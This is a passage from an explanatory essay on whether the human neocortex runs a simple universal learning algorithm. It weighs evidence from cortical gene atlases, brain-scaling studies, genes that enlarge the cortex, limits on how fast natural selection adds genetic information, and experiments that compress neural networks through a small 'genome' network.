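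The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that genes build finished visual circuits in one place and finished auditory circuits in another. Cannell treats it as decisive, together with evidence that some blind people who navigate by echoes process the echoes in their visual cortex. It is weaker evidence for a universal algorithm, because vision and hearing are both senses that reach the cortex through an orderly relay. Swapping one for the other does not show that either cortical area could have learned grammar.

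The blurred vision is hard to interpret. Cannell suggests that crude surgery could have caused it. The fibres that grew into the auditory relay also seem to have come mainly from a class of retinal cell that carries only coarse detail. But the sideways connections changed only partly, which suggests that the auditory cortex had some wiring of its own that visual experience did not fully overwrite.

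### How much the areas differ

Even defenders of cortical uniformity admit that it is approximate. Douglas and Martin call the six-layered neocortex "something of a unicorn", because the number of visible layers depends on the area and the stain. They believe in a basic "canonical" circuit but concede that it "has proved elusive". Their version comes from recordings in the cat's primary visual cortex, and *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* treats how well it applies to other species as an open question.

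Researchers can now read which genes are active in individual cells, which makes the differences much easier to see. *Single cell spatial transcriptome reveals cell type organization in the macaque cortex* sorted the cells of 143 cortical regions into 264 types and found that the mix varied by region. It also identified primate cell types that mice lack, concentrated in layer 4, where most signals from the senses arrive. Mountcastle's claim that the primate cortex expanded without new kinds of cell was at least too strong.

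Some of the differences appear well before birth. *Spatial transcriptomics reveals human cortical layer and area specification* (2025) mapped more than 18 million cells from human fetuses. Most areas shaded gradually into their neighbours, but a sharp boundary separated the first and second visual areas by the twentieth week of pregnancy, before the eyes had seen anything. In young mice, the areas for touch and vision develop different inhibitory circuits. NeuroBriefs (2025), summarising the work of Ghezzi and colleagues, points out that mice are born blind but need touch immediately to nurse and huddle.

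The latest studies of wiring offer some support to both sides. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and between layers and areas. Mountcastle would have expected such a widespread rule, although the study covered only visual areas. *Cell-type-specific parallel pathways in the canonical cortical microcircuit*, a 2026 preprint, found two channels inside the supposedly basic circuit, each with a largely separate group of inhibitory neurons. This makes the circuit more complicated than the usual diagram with one box per layer, but leaves open whether it varies between areas.

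Uniformity is also hardest to establish in the association cortex, the tissue most involved in abstract thought, where Hawkins's argument most needs it. *Multimodal gradients unify local and global cortical organization*, a 2025 study that combined brain scans with anatomical maps, found the greatest variation within single areas there. The ferret experiments did not examine this tissue.

None of these studies compared learning rules. A list of a cell's active genes does not show how its connections change with experience, and engineers routinely use one rule to train networks with very different layouts. A single learning rule with many regional adjustments would fit the evidence. But the adjustments would be part of the innate prior and would add to what the genome has to specify. A genome that specified only one column and how many times to copy it could not produce the cortex that these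 atlases show.

### Bigger brains from longer growth

The neocortex may have grown quickly because the whole brain grew, which would be an explanation unrelated to algorithms. *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995), by Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington, compared the brains of 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores. The size of a whole brain predicted the size of most of its parts, with the main exception being the part that handles smell. As brains got bigger, nearly every part grew, and the neocortex grew the most.

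Finlay and Darlington linked this pattern to the order in which neurons form. A brain structure starts as a pool of precursor cells, which divide and then stop dividing as they turn into neurons. Structures reach this point in much the same order in all the mammals they examined. The medulla, at the base of the brain, reaches it early, and the neocortex reaches it late. If growth lasts longer, the late structures gain the most, because their precursors have time for the most extra divisions.

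Suppose, for illustration, that two pools each start with one cell and double every two days. The first stops on day 10 with 32 cells, and the second on day 20 with 1,024. If both keep dividing for 50% longer at the same rate, the first stops on day 15 with about 181 cells, nearly six times as many as before, and the second stops on day 30 with 32,768, which is 32 times as many. This single change in timing enlarges both structures and greatly increases the size of the later one relative to the earlier one.

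A follow-up paper from 2001, *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, found that for 9 of 11 brain structures, an animal's taxonomic group and body size mattered less than how the structures varied together. If brain structures grow together like this, selection for almost any ability would tend to enlarge the whole brain apart from the olfactory parts. For example, human ancestors might have gained a large neocortex through selection for accurate throwing and found other uses for it later. The timing of the expansion would then reflect growth schedules, regardless of what the cortex computes.

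Longer growth also alters the wiring. Charvet (2017) reports that neurons connecting one part of the cortex to another become disproportionately common as development lengthens. These neurons lie mostly in the upper layers. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* (2026) notes that the number and types of neurons in each layer are closely related to an area's pattern of connections. So a large cortex can have different internal proportions from a small one without any gene specifying those proportions separately, and some apparent redesigns may be the result of the old growth process running for longer.

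Robert Barton and Paul Harvey disputed the constraint in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals* (2000). They found that the neocortex was about five times as large in primates as in insectivores, even allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. They also found that strongly connected structures had changed size together, independently of the rest of the brain, as if selection had acted on whole functional systems.

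The two findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The volume of the neocortex varies about 100,000-fold from shrew to whale. On the logarithmic scale such studies use, a fivefold difference is only 14 per cent of that range. Total brain size can therefore predict most of the variation among mammals without accounting for a fivefold difference that matters greatly to a primate.

Later tests have mostly favoured Barton and Harvey. Hager and colleagues (2012), in *Genetic architecture supports mosaic brain evolution and independent brain–body size regulation*, found separate genetic influences on the sizes of seven brain parts in mice, and these sizes were barely correlated. In 2014, Barton and Chris Venditti reported that apes, including humans, have a larger cerebellum for the size of their neocortex than monkeys do. This also complicates the idea that the neocortex alone made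 human minds different. According to The Scientist's *Evolution of mammalian brains*, each species has characteristic brain proportions, which differ between groups of mammals. In tree shrews, for example, the telencephalon, which includes the neocortex, takes up 61 per cent of the brain and the cerebellum 13 per cent.

The developmental constraint now looks like a strong tendency that selection can override. This makes it more plausible that selection enlarged the human neocortex because of the neocortex's function. But it gives little support to Hawkins's argument, because a part of the brain that can grow separately from the rest can also grow without any change to its circuit.

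### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Geneticists have found some of the changes that could have produced this growth. About five million years ago, after the human and chimpanzee lines separated, part of a gene called ARHGAP11A was duplicated. A later change to a single DNA letter altered how cells splice the new copy's RNA, which gave its protein a different ending. This new gene, ARHGAP11B, makes certain precursor cells divide more often before they become neurons. In 2015, Marta Florio and colleagues showed that adding it to fetal mice increased the number of these cells. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues put it into marmosets, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex.

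The marmosets were never born, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But in 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues raised mice with the gene to adulthood, and these mice had a larger neocortex and did better on tests of flexible memory. Having more of the same cortex seems to have been useful to them, even though nobody had designed a new circuit for it.

The NOTCH2NL genes act on the same pool of precursor cells in a different way. They are partial copies of NOTCH2, a gene that helps control when precursors stop dividing. Chimpanzees and gorillas have only broken copies. In human ancestors, one copy was repaired about three to four million years ago and began to work, and further copying followed. The proteins from these genes delay precursors from becoming neurons, so the pool grows larger and eventually produces more neurons. People who lack the stretch of chromosome 1 that contains these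 genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones, though other genes in the same stretch may contribute.

Such changes can have large effects because precursor cells multiply by doubling. Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, and estimates for chimpanzees run from about 6 to 7.5 billion. One to one and a half extra rounds of doubling in every precursor pool would close the gap. The real history was surely more complicated. Neither gene's share of the increase is known, and a bigger brain also needs a bigger skull and much more energy. But the arithmetic shows how a few changes to the number of cells could greatly enlarge the cortex without altering the instructions for wiring it.

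### What fast growth is evidence for

The growth was fast only compared with the time it takes to evolve a new organ. Tripling in three million years, or about 120,000 generations of 25 years, means an average increase of less than a thousandth of one per cent per generation. People's brains differ in size by far more than that, and part of the difference is inherited, so selection had ample variation to act on.

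Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that growth in brain size alone could largely account for the human mind, if it increased the brain's general capacity to process information and share it among memory, attention and learning. They think that many tests said to reveal a special human ability measure this capacity instead. Suppose an animal has to judge whether a run of high notes is followed by an equal number of low ones. If it can keep track of only two notes, it will succeed with short sequences and fail with long ones, and an observer might conclude that it lacks the concept of matching. Piantadosi calls theories that rely on one special cognitive change "silver bullet theories" in Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*.

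If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, there is a strong argument that the last step was small. Their theory has much less bearing on the size of the earlier steps. The common ancestor of living mammals had a neocortex at least 175 million years ago, so evolution had a very long time to refine the circuit before the human line began adding copies of it. The neocortex's layered sheet may not be essential, since some birds solve difficult problems without one.

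Hawkins's inference to a simple algorithm therefore fails. A complicated column is no harder to copy than a simple one, so fast growth is about equally likely whether the algorithm is simple or complicated.

Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so selection would not have kept a tripled cortex that did no good. A circuit tuned to one size might have stopped working when enlarged, but the neocortex has kept working over a 100,000-fold range of sizes, which suggests that whatever it does improves with scale. Short learning rules in machines also improve with scale, which gives the simple-algorithm hypothesis some support. But this support comes from the larger cortex being useful, and it would be just as strong if the growth had taken fifty million years.

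The short time since the split from chimpanzees is better evidence against a long series of unrelated new mechanisms, each evolved from scratch. It is compatible with many small modifications to the old circuit, including some that improved learning. The number of modifications that could have occurred depends on how much information selection can add to a genome in a few hundred thousand generations.

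## How much genetic information selection could add in human evolution

Selection adds information to a genome by ruling out alternatives. Suppose half of a population has blue eyes and half has brown, both colours breed true, and every brown-eyed animal dies before it can breed. The next generation will all have blue eyes. Killing half the animals has settled one yes-or-no question, which is one bit. If half the animals also have long ears and half have short ears, regardless of eye colour, only a quarter have both favoured traits, so settling both questions at once means killing three quarters. Each further question halves the survivors again.

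The same calculation can be done using births. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, considers a pair of parents with 16 children. If the population is to stay the same size, only two of the 16 can breed, on average. That is one in eight, so selection can supply at most log₂(8) = 3 bits in that generation. In general, a pair with B offspring allows at most log₂(B/2) bits. Because this limit grows logarithmically, high fertility raises it only slowly, and even a fish that lays a million eggs gets only about 19 bits.

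Robert Worden published this limit in 1995 and defended it in a postscript, Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. He measures information in animals' bodies and behaviour, not in their DNA. For example, if selection narrows the weights in a population from 50 kilograms give or take 10 to 50 give or take 5, the population has gained one bit. The limit is an upper bound, because many deaths are accidents unrelated to genes and all the traits under selection share the available bits.

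### The sum for humans

The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6.5 million years ago, a figure near the middle of the estimates. At 25 years per generation, that is 260,000 generations. If selection added one bit per generation, the total would be 260,000 bits, or about 32 kilobytes, roughly the size of a plain text file of 5,000 words. This total has to cover changes throughout the body, including those to upright walking, sweating, digestion and defences against disease.

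Selection adds less information about the brain than about the whole body. In a 1995 paper, Worden put the usual rate for any one part of the body at "a small fraction of a bit per generation". In 2022 he used a tenth of a bit per generation as an illustration for the nervous system. Over 260,000 generations, that comes to 26,000 bits, or about a page of text.

One bit a generation may be too low for humans. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that many embryos and infants used to die, so about two out of every eight to twelve survived. That would give 2 to 2.6 bits a generation, and 65 to 84 kilobytes in total. *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, a critical essay, notes that selection also acts among sperm, without any animal having to die, but a sperm's success can hardly depend on genes that act only in the brain.

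Animal brains have been evolving for over 500 million years, which Worden estimates to be 100 million generations. At a tenth of a bit per generation, selection could have put at most about 10 million bits into the design of any brain. The human brain did most of its growing in the last two million years, less than 1 per cent of that time, so Worden concludes that at most a few per cent of its design can be new, and that the enlargement must consist of "more neural circuits, rather than different neural circuits". His figures would allow an even smaller share of new design, because two million years is 80,000 generations, which at a tenth of a bit each gives 8,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the 10 million.

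On this view, language had to be built mainly from abilities that primates already had. According to *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, Worden's 1995 paper concluded that evolution had no time to produce a "language acquisition device", an inborn faculty for learning grammar. In the 2022 paper, Worden argues against a proposal by Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that the key to grammar appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years. He supposes that this key needed 24 bits of new design. With some 10,000 people breeding at the time, he puts the chance that one of them had the right combination at about 1 in 2,000.

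That argument does not work as it stands. Worden rejects accounts that need an event less likely than one in a billion, but 1 in 2,000 is far more likely than that. He also counts only one generation. Over 100,000 years there would have been about 4,000 generations and 40 million people. Since 24 bits allow about 17 million combinations, the right one should have appeared about twice. A much more elaborate change in one jump would still be very unlikely, but nobody knows how many bits this particular change needed.

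### What recombination does to the limit

David MacKay, a physicist at Cambridge, disputed the speed limit in 1999 and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a genome is a row of G switches, each in a good or a bad position, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and then the less fit half dies, which is one bit of selection by the earlier reckoning. The population gained at most about one bit per generation when mutation was the only source of variety, but on the order of √G bits when parents mixed their genes.

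Suppose each animal's genome has 10,000 switches, each set at random to good or bad. The average animal has 5,000 good ones, with a typical spread of 50 either way. If only the better half of the population survives to reproduce, the next generation starts with an average of about 5,040. Without sex, the gains soon stop because copies of the best existing genomes take over, and further gains depend on new mutations. Sex shuffles the survivors' switches into new combinations, which restores most of the spread, and each later round adds about 30 more good switches. After ten generations the average is about 5,320.

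Worden objects that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting. The objection has some merit, because half the switches would be good by chance. But a stricter count also exceeds Worden's limit. After ten generations, each switch is good about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. By the standard measure of distance between two probabilities, that difference is 0.003 bits per switch, so 10,000 switches hold about 30 bits, while Worden's limit allows ten.

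Worden's main objection is to treating fitness as a sum. He argues that it is more like a product, in which a single zero makes the whole product zero. For example, cells release energy through a cycle of chemical reactions, each with its own enzyme, and if one enzyme fails, the whole cycle stops. The problem is greater for an eye or a brain, because so many parts have to fit together.

MacKay's argument still works if each good switch multiplies fitness by 1.01 instead of adding a point, because the same animals would rank in the top half and survive. The problem arises when a single bad switch is fatal. That may well be the case for a new protein or circuit that does nothing until most of its parts are in place. It is much less true of the variation within a living population, where nearly every animal already has working enzymes and differs from its neighbours in how well they work. Many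 traits vary in this way, with large numbers of genes each making a small difference.

Worden also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Only about one animal in a trillion would have it by chance, so he divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2 per cent. One animal in 16 has the first stage by chance. Its descendants need about 130 generations to make up half the population, and then the second stage can begin. The ten stages take 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation.

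Sex can speed this up if the stages don't have to come in order, though Worden writes that he can think of no way for it to do so. If each stage helps by itself, all ten can spread at the same time in different animals, and sex will bring them together. The 40 bits would then take little more than 130 generations, and other traits could improve meanwhile. Worden's slow rate fits an organ whose parts are useless until earlier parts are there, but it is wrong for a trait that many genes influence separately.

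MacKay's rate cannot have lasted either. For a genome of 100 million bits, his model allows roughly 10,000 bits per generation, so the genome would be perfect after some tens of thousands of generations, well under a million years. Real species do not run out of improvements that quickly. The model starts with good versions of every switch already common in the population, whereas a real lineage has to wait for most of them to arise by mutation.

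### A bound that depends on population size

A more general result comes from Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They proved that

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

where D is the information that selection has put into the population and ΔD is how much it grows in one generation. To see what D means, imagine running the same stretch of evolution many times, with selection and without it. Chance makes the outcomes vary in both cases, and D measures, in bits, how far selection has shifted them. If selection always produces the same letters at n places in the DNA, D is at least 2n bits, because each letter is one of four.

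N is the number of individuals, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones in which selection acts on both parents. C, the cost of selection, measures how unequal the individuals' chances of reproducing are. C is the sum of x·w·log₂w over all genotypes, where x is a genotype's share of the population and w is its fitness relative to the average. The angle brackets denote an average over all the states the population might be in.

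If half the animals die and the rest reproduce equally, the survivors have a w of 2 and the dead contribute nothing, so C = ½ × 2 × log₂2 = 1, which is Worden's one bit. The new bound multiplies this by kN, which is 20,000 for a sexual species of 10,000 individuals.

Population size matters because each parent in each generation is drawn separately, and selection can slightly bias each draw. Weak selection makes the best use of this. If only carriers of a new mutation can breed, the mutation takes over at once, but the population gains just one bit per unit of cost. If the mutation gives only a tiny advantage, the population can gain up to N bits per unit. Most of the cost of strong selection goes toward making a variant spread quickly, and the speed of its spread doesn't affect the final genome. Hledík and colleagues attribute the stricter earlier limits to the models used by Worden and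 the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which left out chance.

In one of their simulations, 40 individuals had 1,000 places in the genome where one variant was about 1 per cent better than the other. Selection held the better variants at an average frequency of about two thirds. Each place held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits, and maintaining this took only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation.

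Hledík and colleagues' example for humans assumes 10,000 individuals and a cost of 0.03, which allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be 600 million bits, a tenth of what the genome could hold. They doubt this happened, because some selection was surely strong and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains. Over 260,000 generations, the same rate would give about 20 megabytes, 600 times the simple limit.

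Selection on one gene also interferes with selection on neighbouring genes. *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* calculates that new advantageous mutations cannot replace old variants faster than about once per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome with a 1 per cent chance of recombination in each generation, and the human genome has about 3,500 of them. That allows at most about 17.5 replacements per generation, or 35 bits if each replacement adds two bits.

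| Basis of the limit | Bits per generation | Total since the split from chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Worden, illustrative share for the brain | 0.1 | 3 kilobytes |
| Simple limit, half the offspring surviving | 1 | 32 kilobytes |
| Interference between neighbouring genes | 35 | 1.1 megabytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, human example | 600 | 20 megabytes |
| MacKay, genome of 100 million bits | up to 10,000 | the model's whole genome, 12.5 megabytes |

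All of these are upper limits, and only the first is for the brain alone. They differ so much that the slowness of selection is not enough to show that the human brain contains little new design. Someone arguing for that conclusion also has to show that the brain's new parts evolved mostly one after another, as in Worden's example, rather than through slight shifts in thousands of genes at once.

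### Keeping what has been added

Copying errors constantly degrade the genetic information that selection has built up, and Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much a genome can keep despite them. Mammals miscopy about one DNA letter in a hundred million per generation, and he assumed that every harmful error must eventually result in one death. One bit of selection per generation could then protect about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes.

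The calculation failed when Yudkowsky wrote a program to check it. The programmer Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a genome can hold scales as the inverse square of the error rate, which for mammals would be 10¹⁶ letters, millions of times more than humans have. A summary of the discussion on LessWrong, an online forum, explains that one death can remove many harmful mutations, not just one as the calculation assumed. If the average animal carries N harmful mutations, the unluckier half carries roughly √N more than the luckier half, so killing the unluckier half removes many at a time. The inverse-square figure assumes that selection always picks out the worst half, which no real environment does, but even imperfect selection removes more than one mutation per death. Yudkowsky added a note to the post withdrawing the 25-megabyte figure.

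The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection. He argued that the number of bits selection chooses need not match the number of functional DNA letters, because cells copy, reverse and move stretches of DNA. If a gene doubles by accident and selection then alters a few letters in the copy, the genome gains a new working gene even though selection changed only those few letters. Yudkowsky accepted this for the rate at which DNA changes, but he still thought that every useful letter needed protection from copying errors.

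### Comparing the two genomes

In an appendix on LibreTexts, Michael Nielsen skips the theory and counts the differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The two genomes differ at about 125 million letters, or 250 million bits at two bits per letter. Nielsen assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, equivalent to about 25 million English words, or 30 King James Bibles. He warns that the true figure might be far lower.

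The figure of 250 million bits almost certainly overstates how much information selection added. It would amount to about 960 bits per generation, nearly a thousand times the simple limit, but most of the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes have nothing to do with selection. At one copying error per hundred million letters each generation, two lines separated for 260,000 generations should differ at about 16 million letters even if no mutation ever helped or harmed anyone. About half of all the differences also arose on the chimpanzee side.

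Better data makes the raw count bigger but not more informative. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* reports that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome cannot be matched letter for letter with another's. The lower figure alone would come to 750 million bits by Nielsen's method. But much of the mismatch consists of repeated, deleted or rearranged stretches. A single mutation can delete a million letters, and describing where the deletion starts and how long it is takes a few dozen bits, not two million.

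A better place to look is DNA that hardly changed in other animals and then changed quickly in humans, which geneticists call human accelerated regions. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 of these regions, with an average length of 260 letters. About 96 per cent lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and nearly half may be enhancers, which control when and where a gene is active.

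Together these regions make up about 780,000 letters, less than 0.03 per cent of the genome. They can be at most about 2.6 per cent of the 1 per cent difference between humans and chimpanzees, which is 30 million letters, though Gadye writes in *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains* that they account for a big portion of it. If selection had chosen every letter in them afresh, it would have added 195 kilobytes, but most of the letters are old, which is how geneticists recognise the regions. Ten selected changes in each region, an invented number that sounds generous, would come to 7.5 kilobytes, well within even the simple limit.

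These regions are an incomplete list of what selection did. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development* describes another 1,581 fast-changing regions, which geneticists found without requiring that the DNA had been stable before. Hledík and colleagues point out that DNA with no detectable sign of selection could still hold a good deal of information, spread thinly over many letters. Not all of the fast change is about the brain, since *The trait-specific timing of accelerated genomic change in the human lineage* also links it to breathing and metabolism.

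The regions' known functions suggest adjustments to old machinery. In *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions*, Pal, Noble and colleagues (2025) traced 1,590 of them to 2,963 genes in neural stem cells. The same stretches of DNA also target these genes in chimpanzees. Yin Shen's laboratory put the human versions of the regions into chimpanzee neurons. According to Gadye, chimpanzee neurons in a dish normally grow only one or two neurites, the thin projections through which nerve cells exchange signals, but the altered cells grew many more.

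A single region can have a visible effect. The review *So Fragile, So Human* describes a variant in one region that increases the activity of the gene SOCS2 and makes human neurons grow longer projections. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that mice with the human version of another region developed a larger neocortex than mice with the chimpanzee version, although the experiment did not control for where in the genome the DNA was inserted. *Genomic approaches for understanding the evolution of the human brain*, a 2026 review by Song, Greenberg and colleagues, still calls the changes behind human behaviour poorly understood.

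### What a small number of bits can do

Even if Worden is right that the human line gained only 32 kilobytes, with 3 of them for the brain, those 3 kilobytes would be enough for a new learning rule. A simple program of 1,000 bits would take up about 4 per cent of them. The limit therefore makes a long list of intricate new mechanisms unlikely, but it cannot show that humans learn with the same procedure as chimpanzees.

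It also can't show that the procedure they share is simple, because Worden's limit for a whole animal brain is 10 million bits, nearly 400 times what he would allow for the human additions.

Bits measure how unlikely a result would have been without selection, not how much the result matters. If one mutation in a thousand in some enhancer makes the brain grow for longer, picking it out takes about 10 bits, whether the cortex ends up 1 per cent larger or twice the size. Any new abilities that the larger brain makes possible add no bits to this count.

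Worden allows one exception to the limit. Suppose a species of mole had lost its eyes because a single gene switched off their growth, while the instructions for building them stayed intact. Its descendants could regain complete eyes within a few generations, thousands of times faster than the limit permits. Worden treats such recoveries as rare and thinks they make no difference in the long run. But a species that has not lost an organ can also benefit from old instructions, by switching them on in a new place or for a longer time. This requires just as little new genetic information, and the accelerated regions look like changes of that sort. The less selection had to add to an ape's brain to make a human one, the more human intelligence must depend on instructions that already existed.

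## How much of the brain the genome can specify

Everything selection has added to the brain has to fit in the genome, and the genome's storage capacity is much easier to calculate than the speed at which selection can fill it. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, which at two bits each hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

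Popular accounts often give 3 gigabytes instead. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used that figure in 2025 in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* and in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. It is roughly the size of a text file of the genome that uses a whole byte, or eight bits, for each letter, although two bits are enough. People also inherit two copies of the genome, but the copies are so alike that the second adds very little information.

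The figure of 775 megabytes is an upper limit on how much the genome can specify about the brain. Much of human DNA shows no sign of selection, and a good part of the rest supports basic cell functions that yeast also needs. Baum's guess of 80 million useful bits would be 10 megabytes.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calculates in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) how much space a full list of the brain's connections would need. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so it takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, to specify which neuron a connection leads to. Listing all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, without recording their strengths. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per connection, and the total is still 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador calls this mismatch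 the genomic bottleneck.

The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection among its 302 neurons. A complete table of which neurons connect to which needs about 91,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome is only about 30 times as long, but the human brain has about 300 million times as many neurons, so the human genome is too small to hold such a table.

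The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours. Zador takes this as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, because it forces evolution to find general wiring rules. The hint is weak, because extra DNA helps only if selection can fill it with useful information and protect that information from copying errors, and much of the lungfish's genome consists of repeated sequences. Even a human genome of that length would be about 15,000 times too small to list every connection in the brain.

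### Rules instead of lists

Experience doesn't have to supply everything the genome cannot list, because the genome can specify connections by rule. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes one line and can wire up a grid of a billion neurons, whose connections would fill several gigabytes if written out. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) calls hereditary information "fundamentally insufficient to pre-wire a fully specified nervous system", which would be true if the genome had to name every connection.

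A genome of 6.2 billion bits can specify at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion different brains, a vanishingly small share of all possible wiring diagrams. But nearly all possible diagrams are random and would be useless to any animal. The genome's limit would show that brains must learn most of what they do only if the useful diagrams were also too irregular for a short rule to generate.

Neurons find their partners partly by using molecular tags on their surfaces. Thirty-seven kinds of tag, each either present or absent, could give every neuron in a human brain its own label. Genes also switch one another on and off, so the same instructions can build many parts. *The Genomic Code* (2024) likens the genome to a compressed model from which development generates an organism, and argues that this indirect description is more robust and evolves more easily than a direct one. One likely reason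 is that a single mutation can then change many parts in a coordinated way.

Animals provide plenty of evidence that growth rules can produce particular skills. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt walks within hours of birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) adds the examples of turtle hatchlings, which head for the sea, and mice, which react defensively to a shape looming over them. The deer mice that Zador describes are stronger evidence, because an experiment ruled out imitation. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still grew up to dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents.

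The early appearance of a skill is, by itself, weaker evidence that the skill is innate, since a fast enough learner might pick it up within days. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* compares real fish with artificial ones to find out which learning algorithms can produce early social behaviour. If an ordinary algorithm can learn a behaviour from the experience a young animal actually gets, we don't need to assume the behaviour is innate.

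Zador thinks most of what animals do comes from their genomes rather than from clever learning algorithms. He imagines a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, competing with one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. If the adults are equally capable, the first species wins, because more of its young survive the month and it can breed sooner. Learning helps when conditions change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might have an innate tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

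Innate mechanisms and learning often work together. Rats have "place cells", neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot. These cells form a map the first time young rats explore outside the nest, so the ability to form one seems innate, but rats must learn a new map for each new environment.

### Passing a network through a small genome

The grid rule is short, but it doesn't encode a particular skill, such as spinning a web. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), from Zador's laboratory, tested whether a short description can do that too. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, they used one artificial neural network as the genome of another.

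Each neuron in the larger network has a binary label, loosely modelled on molecular tags. The small "genome" network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair generates the larger network. The researchers trained the larger network briefly on a task, adjusted the genome network to reproduce the resulting connections as closely as it could, and used it to generate a new larger network. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured how well a newly generated network performed before any training.

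| Task | Compression | Before training | After ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Reading handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten classes | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | up to about 3,500-fold | nearly the fully trained score | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to the fully trained score | – |

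Random guessing would score 10 per cent on the first three rows. The digit-reading network has 636,010 adjustable numbers, while the genome network that produced the 94 per cent result has 1,973. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome had encoded the arrangement of the connections as well as their typical strengths.

The compressed knowledge helped with some new tasks but not others. A network generated for digits learned to recognise items of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started at random. A network generated for colour photographs did much better on house numbers, learning as quickly as one that had inherited all the original connections, even though its genome was 92 times smaller. When only the first layer was passed on, the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, while an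 uncompressed copy needed 4.8. Passing on only the last two layers slowed learning, presumably because they were specific to the photographs.

The cheetah results suggest another benefit of compression. Uncompressed networks often scored well in odd ways, such as sliding along on the animal's back, while the compressed ones produced ordinary running. Under 50 per cent stronger gravity, the compressed networks started badly but adapted much faster, because the uncompressed ones had to unlearn tricks that no longer worked well.

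Zador's 2019 paper claims that innate wiring lets animals learn very rapidly. The result hardest to reconcile with this claim comes from the photographs, where the compressed networks started at a higher level than ordinary ones but then improved along the same curve. A genome can evidently store skill without storing a faster way to learn, so the innate abilities of newborn animals don't by themselves explain why animals need so little data.

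There are also two reasons not to apply the compression figures directly to brains. First, the best ratio, 3,500, is about 1/170 of what a human brain would need. Shuvaev and colleagues expect larger networks to compress further, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one digit to each label, but this argument sets just a minimum size for the genome. It doesn't guarantee that a genome so small could encode anything useful. Second, their method copies what each generation has learned back into the genome, which real animals cannot do. The experiments show that compact genomes for these skills exist, but not how hard it would be for natural selection to produce one.

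Real development is also partly random, whereas the decoding here is exact. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genome specifies a range of likely strengths for each connection, and the actual strength is drawn at random from that range during development.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, June 2026) applied the idea to repeated modules, which makes it more relevant to the neocortex. The researchers gave networks a stream of ones and zeros and two tests of working memory. One test was to report whether the number of ones among the last few digits was odd or even, and the other was to compare the latest digit with earlier ones. Each time a network passed 98 per cent accuracy, the researchers added a copy of its existing module and required the network to remember one more digit.

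Copying the wiring inside a module worked, but earlier research had found that copying the wiring between modules did not. Hamidi and colleagues therefore had a small genome network generate the connections between modules, and compared this with training those connections directly. With modules of 80 neurons, each new module adds 6,400 connections to learn in direct training, whereas the genome network stayed almost the same size however many modules there were. For modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated connections were also more robust to random disturbance.

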